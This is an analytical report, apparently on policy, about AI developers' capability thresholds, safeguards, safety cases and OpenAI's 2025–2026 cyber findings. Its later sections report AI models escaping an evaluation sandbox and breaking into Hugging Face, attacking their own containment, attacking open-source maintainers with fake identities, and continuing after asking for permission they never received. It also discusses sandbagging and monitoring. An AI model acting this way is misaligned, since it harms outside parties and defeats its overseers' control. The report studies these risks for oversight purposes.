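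Google DeepMind has kept the alert threshold but dropped the fixed 6x interval. It can test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. This is sensible when nobody knows the right interval, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has tested often enough.

### Claude Opus 4 and the unproven threshold

As developers used fixed margins less, they relied more on precautionary classification. This means treating a model as having crossed a threshold when they cannot rule this out through testing, even if no test has confirmed it. In effect, they compare the threshold with the highest plausible estimate of the model's ability instead of the best estimate.

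Acting on the upper estimate of a model's ability creates a margin whose size depends on how precise the tests are. Suppose a model's true ability could be 2.3 times the measured one. A developer that acts on the upper figure will add safeguards when measured ability reaches about 43 percent of the threshold. That is 1.2 doublings early, or almost five months if capability doubles every four months. More precise tests would cause fewer false alarms but give less warning.

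Anthropic made the best-known decision of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, which concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, but it could no longer clearly do so because Opus 4's knowledge in this area had improved so much. The company called the step precautionary and provisional. It ruled out the need for ASL-3 in Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day.

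One reason for doubt was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. But a better plan is still far from a working weapon, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer found that AI helped much less in practice. Neither result could have settled the question in May.

Anthropic then added classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous material, and exempted some trusted users from them. It also strengthened its defences against theft of the weights. The restrictions on users were narrow, and most people would rarely encounter them.

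Anthropic could act at once because it had prepared. In September 2023, it was already working on the ASL-3 measures and expected that they might become relevant "in the next year or two". Opus 4 came out 20 months later. The forecast was loose but good enough to start work. If the safeguards had not been ready, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force would have required the company to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

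### When precaution is worth its cost

If Opus 4 was in fact below the threshold, Anthropic spent money and staff time on a danger that wasn't there, and its classifiers probably blocked some legitimate biologists. Whether that was worthwhile depends on a simple comparison. A safeguard is justified if

p × s × H > C

A safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the damage it is expected to prevent. That amount is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, multiplied by the expected damage if it does and has no safeguard, multiplied by the share of that damage the safeguard would prevent. If the expected damage is $10 billion and a $50 million safeguard would prevent half of it, the safeguard is worth having when the chance is above 1 percent. A long pause that prevented the same share but cost $2 billion would be worth it only if the chance were above 40 percent. These figures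 are illustrative, but they show why "we cannot rule it out" is a strong argument for narrow classifiers and a much weaker one for stopping development.

Precaution also makes labels less informative. "ASL-3" might mean that Anthropic has found a dangerous ability or that its tests have become too easy to rule one out. If a developer gives the same label to several generations of models, an outsider can't tell whether the danger is growing. Developers could easily fix this by stating with each label whether they have confirmed the capability or only failed to rule it out.

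A developer that has already added the safeguards also has less reason to pay for a study to determine whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in May 2025 that Opus 4 needed more detailed study. More than a year later, in version 3.4, it still promised to "maintain or improve" the protections, by then as its standing plan for any model able to help with such weapons. That is reasonable if models keep improving, since a later one may well cross the threshold even if Opus 4 did not. But it means people should not expect provisional safeguards to be temporary.

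The main advantage of acting early is that the developer doesn't need to know when a model will cross the threshold. Anthropic's protections were in place a month after o3 matched the virologists, years before most of FRI's experts had expected that result. But precaution works only when the tests leave visible doubt. If a model deliberately underperforms, or testers use poor prompts, the results may look like clear evidence of safety, and nobody will think to be cautious. A developer therefore still needs a margin for errors it doesn't know about. It should also define what evidence would rule out a danger, because otherwise staff can always find some doubt, or dismiss it.

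### Margins and timelines in the EU code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these ideas into commitments. Companies can sign it to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing does not prove that they do. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed this chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

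For each systemic risk, signatories define tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A company must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The European Union doesn't set a number, but the margin must be appropriate to the risk and account for three sources of error: the model may improve after the tests, the tests may not have brought out its full ability or similar tests may have been inaccurate before, and safeguards may fail or be circumvented. A company whose past assessments were too optimistic should therefore leave a wider margin. Every company must describe its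 margins in the report it submits to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The code also requires a company to estimate, for every risk with tiers, when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template for company safety frameworks, based mainly on the code, has a separate section for these estimates (METR, 2025).

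This is more specific than anything about forecasting in OpenAI's version 2. The code also requires companies to act before a threshold is crossed. If a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it has to take measures to keep the risk acceptable before proceeding. But the code sets no standard of accuracy for the estimates it requires, so a company could satisfy the wording with a very wide range. Publishing old estimates beside the actual dates would give companies a reason to make their estimates useful.

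The code lets companies decide when to run lighter tests, but they must justify the trigger points they choose. Its suggestions include time, training compute, stages of development and the computing power a model uses when answering. A company could therefore adopt Anthropic's old combination of a compute interval and a three-month limit.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it meets the code, sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The top cyber tier closely matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory", and harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to deal with manipulation than testing beforehand, but the code requires tiers for this risk.

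OpenAI gives one example of a safety margin: it treats a threshold as crossed when it is "unable to rule out" that a model has reached it. This addresses the code's concern about weak tests. It does less to address improvements after a test, because the rule adds no safeguards for a model that is clearly below a threshold today, however fast the model is approaching it. OpenAI also says it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, but it does not say how much it adds for later gains.

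OpenAI's summary, released on 28 May 2026, does not estimate when a model will reach a higher tier. OpenAI may have given an estimate to the AI Office, which is entitled to the full, unredacted framework. If the summary had included even a rough range for the top cyber tier, readers could have checked it against OpenAI's warning in August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

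## Protecting: tying safeguards to capability levels

In a capability-based policy, trigger rules require the developer to act on warnings. They set out what the developer must do when a model reaches, or seems about to reach, a certain capability level. OpenAI has written two sets of trigger rules, one in the Beta version of its framework and one in version 2.

### The two sets of rules

The Beta set three "safety baselines", for security, release and further development, based on a model's risk level before mitigation. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach "high" or "critical" risk, it had to have the safeguards working by the time the model got there. Restricting the model to trusted users could count as a safeguard. Version 2 tied the duties to High and Critical capability instead.

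| | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model reaches the level | If it is "forecasted to reach" the level, have safeguards ready by then | Start work on safeguards when it "appears likely to cross" the threshold |
| Release | Only at "medium" risk or lower after mitigation | At High, only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only at "high" risk or lower after mitigation | At Critical, only with sufficient safeguards during development |
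| If safeguards for the top level are missing | Stop work that increases capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified them |
| Security | Hardened by the time a model reaches "high" | High-standard controls while a High model is in development |

Forecasts mattered more in the Beta because they set the deadline for finishing safeguards. Version 2 sets no such deadline, although OpenAI can't release a model until its safeguards are sufficient. But a dangerous model can do harm even before release if someone steals it or it escapes its developer's control. Version 2 partly addresses this risk by requiring additional safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

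Version 2 has an appendix of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would therefore have to halt development until it had written the missing standard. Read literally, the clause requiring this halt would let OpenAI resume once it had "specified" the safeguards, even if it had not built them. The separate rule that Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development would prevent this, if OpenAI applies the two rules together. Unlike the Beta, the newer clause makes no exception for work that makes a model safer.

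The safeguards OpenAI must have at High depend on the category. In biology, it needs strong security and, before releasing the model, safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model itself before using it widely inside the company, because a model that can break into other systems might get past OpenAI's own controls. In AI self-improvement, it needs only strong security. OpenAI treats High in this category largely as an early warning. By the time a model reaches it, the company should have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical will require.

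### A Safeguards Report for one danger

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, and evidence of how well they work. It also assesses the remaining risk and notes important limitations.

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that has reached High capability in biology, and the danger is that a novice could use it to get help with a biological weapon. The table shows how such a report might begin, with safeguards and measurements adapted from version 2's appendix.

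| Route to harm | Safeguard | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|---|
| The novice asks for help and the model gives it | Training the model to refuse; removing dangerous material from its training data | How much effort experts need to obtain dangerous help |
| The novice gets past the refusals | Monitoring to detect misuse, with bans for offenders | Share of test misuse it detects, and share of its alarms that are correct |
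| The novice poses as a scientist to get wider access | Identity checks and vetting | How often testers pass checks that they should fail |
| The novice obtains a stolen copy of the weights | Security controls | Outside audits and simulated break-ins |

For each safeguard, OpenAI also has to choose an efficacy threshold, meaning a result good enough to rely on. For refusals, the threshold might be that a team of experts obtains no dangerous help in 200 hours of trying.

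The remaining risk is harder to assess because it depends on all the routes together. The next table uses invented figures and combines the first two routes, since both use an ordinary account.

| Route | Share of the risk without safeguards | Reduction from safeguards | Share of the original risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 90% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Trusted account | 8% | 90% | 0.8% |
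| Stolen weights | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.7% |

Stolen weights were the smallest part of the original risk but are the largest part of what remains. If OpenAI made its safeguards for ordinary accounts ten times as effective, removing 99.9 percent of the risk from those accounts, the total risk would fall to about 1.9 percent of its original level. Raising the reduction for stolen weights from 50 to 90 percent would have the same effect. The shares could change, because attackers may switch to another route when one becomes difficult.

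Tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of models. When testers fail to get past a safeguard, they show only that they couldn't with the skills, time and methods they had. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that the limits of red teaming can undermine the validity of safety assessments. It is therefore useful that OpenAI's appendix includes evidence from outside the company's own tests, such as jailbreaks that people have used on earlier models and the results of public competitions to find new ones.

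The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. It can recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes, such as a more limited release. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. If the leadership approves the release, it formally accepts the remaining risk.

### Protecting against the model and against thieves

The novice is a malicious user, but a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could cause harm without any malicious user. Checking customers' identities would not prevent that harm.

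Version 2 sets out several arguments OpenAI could use to show such a model is safe enough. OpenAI could argue that the model can't do the harmful task on its own, that its values lead it to avoid harm, or that it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out. It could also argue that people and other AI systems can catch a harmful action in time, or that the model lacks access to the tools and networks it would need. OpenAI has to address every plausible route to harm it knows of with at least one of these arguments.

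Some of these arguments become weaker as models improve. A developer can't rely on a model's lack of ability once it can work alone for long periods. Evidence of good values or obedience comes largely from watching a model behave, and that evidence is less convincing if the model can recognize a test. The developer of a very capable model therefore has to depend more on oversight and limiting what the model can access.

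OpenAI's practice has moved in this direction. In its November 2026 account of its risk management, OpenAI wrote that it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. The company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

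Version 2 also suggests testing whether a model can get past simpler, weaker versions of the controls that contain it. If it can, the developer has early warning that the real controls need strengthening before a more capable model arrives.

Securing the model's weights matters for both kinds of danger. Monitoring and identity checks work only while the model runs on systems the developer controls, so someone who steals the weights can avoid them. This is a good reason to require strong security at the High capability level in every Tracked Category.

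OpenAI's security standard for High is a list of practices, such as giving employees only the access they need, keeping several layers of defence, and having outside auditors check the controls regularly. The list does not specify which attackers these practices must stop. Karnofsky's example named one, requiring that a terrorist group be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI follows its list without learning whether the weights are safe from attackers such as a foreign intelligence agency.

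### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI gives no number for how much risk may remain once that risk is "sufficiently" minimized. The Beta didn't either, but it described the permitted level in words. In biology, a model at "medium" could give experts meaningful help in making a known threat, but couldn't do the same for people with only basic training.

The Beta's method was to rerun the capability tests with safeguards in place. In version 2, OpenAI rejects this method as flawed and promises a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. One problem is that testing a model's answers can show the effect of refusals, but not of identity checks or protection of the weights. The newer method covers more kinds of safeguard but sets no fixed test for when the remaining risk is low enough. In practice, the Safety Advisory Group must be confident that it is, and the leadership must agree.

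This leaves room for good judgement, but it also leaves room for a company under pressure to lower its standard without changing the text of its policy. An efficacy threshold for each safeguard helps a little, because staff can compare a result with a figure, but OpenAI has not published a rule that connects those figures to an acceptable total.

### The case for numerical limits

A developer or government could set a limit on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold and defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

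Other industries use limits of this kind. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

In many industries, companies must keep risks between two such limits "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must usually keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Applying this standard to OpenAI would make "sufficiently minimize" clearer, since the company would have to explain why it rejected a further safeguard. Safeguards can be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

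Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that sets its limit in advance is less able to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. It can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for biology and cybersecurity, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. It also remains free to adopt better safeguards as they appear. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, but not how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict.

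The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. The Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey shows how much this matters. Taken at face value, its median estimates imply that certain AI capabilities add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic, and that safeguards cut this increase to 0.1 points.

Suppose a government permitted an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a figure borrowed from the UK nuclear industry. The safeguards would leave ten times that much risk, so the model would fail. But if the experts had overestimated the added risk by a factor of ten, and the safeguards removed the same share of it, the remaining risk would be 1 in 10,000 and the model would pass. These experts misjudged the date of one capability by more than five years, so a tenfold error in their risk estimate is easy to imagine.

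A strict limit would also reward a company for producing low estimates. Someone would have to decide how to weigh possible deaths against benefits such as new medicines, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do so. Kasirzadeh examined company policies, mainly Anthropic's first, and found that specific quantitative thresholds lacked a rigorous justification.

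Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then identify the capability level at which the risk would be too great without safeguards. It would still base most decisions on capability tests, which are more reliable. If risk estimates improved, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly. Even a poor estimate has some value here, because the company has to disclose its assumptions about attackers and defences, which others can then challenge.

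### Safety cases

A safety case is a middle way between a fixed number and an unexplained judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the aim of a safety case as showing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that holds for a model only trusted scientists can use may not hold for the same model on a public website.

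A Safeguards Report already contains much of the material for a safety case. In the novice example, the main claim would be that the release does not give novices a significantly better chance of making a biological weapon. A claim about each route would support it, each with its own evidence. One such claim might be that testers rarely pass the identity checks. The case would also have to justify the steps connecting these claims by explaining why the list of routes is complete, why the testers were as skilled as likely attackers, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. A critic could then challenge a particular step.

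Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for AI and expects that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but wants a clear argument that others can check. Ideally, the argument would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Developers therefore still need to estimate risk, but a safety case lets them make a reasoned argument while their estimates remain poor.

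OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Developers would need a positive argument for safety whatever their capability tests had found, whereas the strictest duties in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework begin when OpenAI has evidence or a forecast that a model is dangerous. The proposed requirement would offer some protection when a developer underestimates a model, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

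The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. A developer should check its training data, avoid rewarding a model for cheating, repeatedly test the barriers around the model, and keep records that nobody can alter. It should also track how often models recognize tests and decide what rates would block progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for using or releasing the finished model.

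OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Aviation engineers can use the known failure rates of an aircraft's parts to estimate the risk of failure for the whole aircraft, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

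By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wrote that he did not know whether the proposal would be enough, but that fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice.

A safety case can still fail because its writers overlooked something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. A safety case based on those tests would have had the same gap. OpenAI paused access to the model, used the failures to design new tests, and improved its alignment and monitoring before restoring limited access.

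### Which safeguards need a long lead time

Pausing access to a model takes effect almost at once, while other safeguards can take years. The following illustrative examples use the lead-time formula to show how far below a threshold a developer would have to start work if its models doubled in capability every four months.

| Time needed | Example | Threshold as a multiple of present capability |
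|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Updating existing refusals | 1.2 |
| 6 months | Setting up a programme to vet users | 2.8 |
| 18 months | Major improvements in security | 23 |
| 3 years | New laws and public defences | 512 |

Once a developer has built safeguards against misuse, it can often extend them to new models quickly. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse earlier ones. The first model to cross a threshold is harder to safeguard. Anthropic began work on its ASL-3 protections at least 20 months before first using them, but it did not have to start again for each later model.

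Trusted access takes longer because it depends on people outside the company. A developer has to decide who qualifies, check their identities and learn which uses are legitimate. OpenAI began some of this work early in cybersecurity. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company was already assuming new models could reach the High capability level. It planned a Frontier Risk Council in which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with its own teams.

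Security work is slow even in an emergency. After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way for its research models to run code. But on 18 August, about a month later, a significant number of research workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused great cost and delay.

If misuse safeguards are late, a developer can postpone the release. But a delay does not protect the weights, which someone could steal as soon as training produces them, or contain a misaligned model that employees are already using. The developer therefore has to finish its security work before training produces a dangerous model, or stop training until that work is done. Security thus depends on a good forecast more than any other safeguard within a company's control.

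Society's defences take longest to build, and no AI company can complete them alone. Version 2 calls on OpenAI to contribute to pandemic preparedness and better cyberdefence, but governments, laboratories and software makers have to do most of the work. A model 512 times below a threshold would probably fail every test of the dangerous ability, so these organisations can't wait until tests detect it. They have to act on a forecast, or strengthen defences that are worth having anyway, such as screening DNA orders and fixing flaws in widely used software.

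## The cycle in practice at OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI's models reached three of the thresholds in version 2 of its framework: High in biology, High in cybersecurity and Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI warned the public before each one, so readers can compare how much notice it gave with how long safeguards take to build. The Critical case also shows what the company did when a model reached a level for which it had no written safeguards.

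### Three warnings

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. It later said it had prepared by strengthening safeguards, doing more testing, working with outside experts and adding security controls. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web for a user, and treated it as High.

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that new models could reach its High capability level in cybersecurity, and it was already planning on that basis. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. To prevent misuse in this area, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, uses classifiers to screen for dangerous material, and runs later checks to find and disrupt abuse. It has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since February.

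On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It designated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

| Threshold | Public warning | Finding | Days from warning to finding | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology | June 2025 | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | At most 46 | Same day |
| High in cybersecurity | December 2025 | 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | At most 66 | Same day |
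| Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026, Astra | 25 | From 3 September |

The two upper limits count from the first day of the month of OpenAI's warning. Even so, every interval is far shorter than the 20 months or more that Anthropic worked on its ASL-3 protections. At that pace, a company that started building safeguards on the day of OpenAI's warning would have finished late each time.

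OpenAI had safeguards in place at each release, so it must have started on at least some of them before it warned the public. A developer sees test results from unfinished models long before anyone else does, and it may prefer to delay a public warning until it has a plan to announce. Public warnings may therefore trail internal ones by weeks or months. The table shows how much notice governments, software makers and other outsiders received, and only OpenAI knows how much its own staff had.

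The 25-day interval for Astra also differs from the other two because OpenAI had already tested the model when it issued the warning in August 2026. The June and December 2025 warnings were about future models. The 25 days were therefore the time OpenAI took to confirm Astra's level. Astra may well have reached Critical before the warning, in which case the public had no lead time.

OpenAI had to pause work on the day of the announcement, and 11 days later many research workloads were still waiting for secure environments. If its staff had expected a Critical model for some time, they had not finished the security work to prepare for it.

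### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 had already strained OpenAI's security work. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on models inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models used a software vulnerability to get out of the sandbox, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

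The harm arose entirely during testing. No customer had asked for the attack, and neither Astra nor any released product was involved. The damage fell far short of version 2's definition of severe harm.

The incident is still a serious problem for the four-step cycle because the evaluation itself created the danger. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, as developers do so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The more thoroughly testers bring out a dangerous ability, the more they depend on the sandbox, so some protection has to be in place before evaluation starts.

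Version 2 requires safeguards against a High cyber model itself only before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, so it does not require them during earlier sandbox evaluations.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the breach. But both those safeguards and monitoring were missing where the models had the most freedom. OpenAI says it had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

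OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. In the original incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point, so a team that was watching would have had more than a day to stop it. The replay is a favourable test, though, because OpenAI designed the new system with this incident in mind.

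### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary test results and expert opinions. Help Net Security stressed in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* that the company had not yet classified the model. Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI collected several kinds of evidence.

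ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 78.5 percent, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training.

It therefore built a newer internal set from 20 high-severity flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. These flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff of 30 April. Astra scored 39.0 percent on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

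The drop from 100 to 39 percent suggests that the original score overstated what Astra could do with unfamiliar flaws, although the newer flaws may also be harder. The comparison with its predecessor is more informative. Astra scored more than three times as high on flaws that neither model could have memorized, and OpenAI reports that Astra used far fewer tokens. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test included only 20 flaws.

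Both benchmarks start from known flaws, so neither directly tests for the Critical threshold. But while working on the newer one, Astra discovered two zero-day flaws and used them in its attack. OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra linked several flaws to move from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

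An outside company, Irregular, also compared the two models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the largest difference was on long attack scenarios.

| Irregular's test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Long attack scenarios | 59% | 27% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, short tasks | 100% | 85% |
| Simulated network attacks, short tasks | 100% | 94% |
| Evasion, short tasks | 52% | 51% |

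Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten long scenarios. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The evasion results make that risk somewhat harder to assess, because an attacker who breaks in easily but gets caught quickly does less damage. OpenAI's Critical definition does not mention evasion.

The evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software is strong, since a genuine success proves the ability on the system tested. Concluding that it could do so in "many" critical systems took judgement, because OpenAI gave no number that would count as many. The company's public account describes successes against browser software and one operating system, and it based its finding on all the evidence together. That was a reasonable reading of an imprecise definition, given how serious the consequences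 of an underestimate would be.

### What OpenAI paused and what it released

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in 2026, and some of the pauses overlapped.

| Reason | Work that OpenAI paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Gradually, one workload at a time |
| Hugging Face incident, July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
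| Hugging Face incident and early evidence on Astra | The largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | 28 August |
| Warning about Astra, 7 August | Activities with Astra that did not meet the stricter controls | As each one met them |
| Escape from a training sandbox, 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 1 October |

The two-week pause covered some of Astra's own training. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. It then resumed smaller runs under tighter controls and used them to check the models' behaviour before restarting the large run on 28 August. At that point it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

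Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered the information. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra came out "a certain number of weeks" late, partly because of the July incident and partly because OpenAI took extra time over safety.

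OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without permission. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The failure rate fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, a large improvement, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, eight attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past classifiers and avoid a ban. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky and watched them across more of their conversations.

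OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's strongest abilities. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government and some companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to widen access through a scheme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. The general version could review code for security problems, but OpenAI said this version would refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a sample attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted these limits would also block some legitimate work by defenders.

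OpenAI relied on alignment training to prevent unauthorized actions, with monitors that could stop a task as a second defence. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of situation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticized the launch announcement for leaving out less flattering results from outside evaluators. In simulations, Astra had attacked open-source maintainers and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. OpenAI published these findings in the system card, so the criticism concerns how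 it presented them. The findings show that a model can pass a test based on the last incident and still misbehave in a different setting.

### The scenario OpenAI had imagined

OpenAI's 2023 Beta described a similar hypothetical case, in which staff expect a cyber risk to become "critical" within six months.

| | The Beta's scenario | Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the warning | A projection from an existing model | Test results from Astra itself |
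| Time before the model reaches the level | Six months | Little or none |
| Response | Stop work on the new model until mitigations are sufficient | Pause work that fails stricter controls and continue the rest |

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, and the warning about Astra came 183 days later, on 7 August. If OpenAI had made a six-month forecast at the release, it would have been very accurate. However, it is easy to choose the right starting point in hindsight, and the definitions of High and Critical do not imply that six months separate them.

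But OpenAI had reason to expect a short interval. Before August, AISI had reported that the newest models were ahead of its trend line for cyber tasks, and OpenAI could see its own prediction loss falling much faster than before. OpenAI could not have predicted from either trend when a model would reach Critical, but the two together would have justified starting work on the safeguards that take longest to put in place.

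OpenAI needed less than two months after the July incident to secure its systems enough to restart its largest run. If it had begun that work in February, six months before Astra's August results, it could probably have finished in time, and the results would have disrupted much less research. The work might also have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since better isolation and monitoring were among the main changes.

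OpenAI may have made such a forecast privately, since version 2 does not require it to publish one. Either the forecast existed and did not prompt enough security work in time, or OpenAI lacked the projection that the Beta's scenario depends on. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but in both cases OpenAI acted on a test result, as it would have done without a forecasting step.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own text

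Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of Astra until it had specified Critical safeguards, and to have sufficient safeguards in place during development and at release. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

Whether OpenAI met its duty to halt depends partly on when that duty began. Under OpenAI's "unable to rule out" rule, it would have begun on 7 August. OpenAI paused the activities that fell short of its new controls, but it did not halt all work on Astra that day. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation was running under those controls. If the duty began only with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had already restarted its largest run four days earlier.

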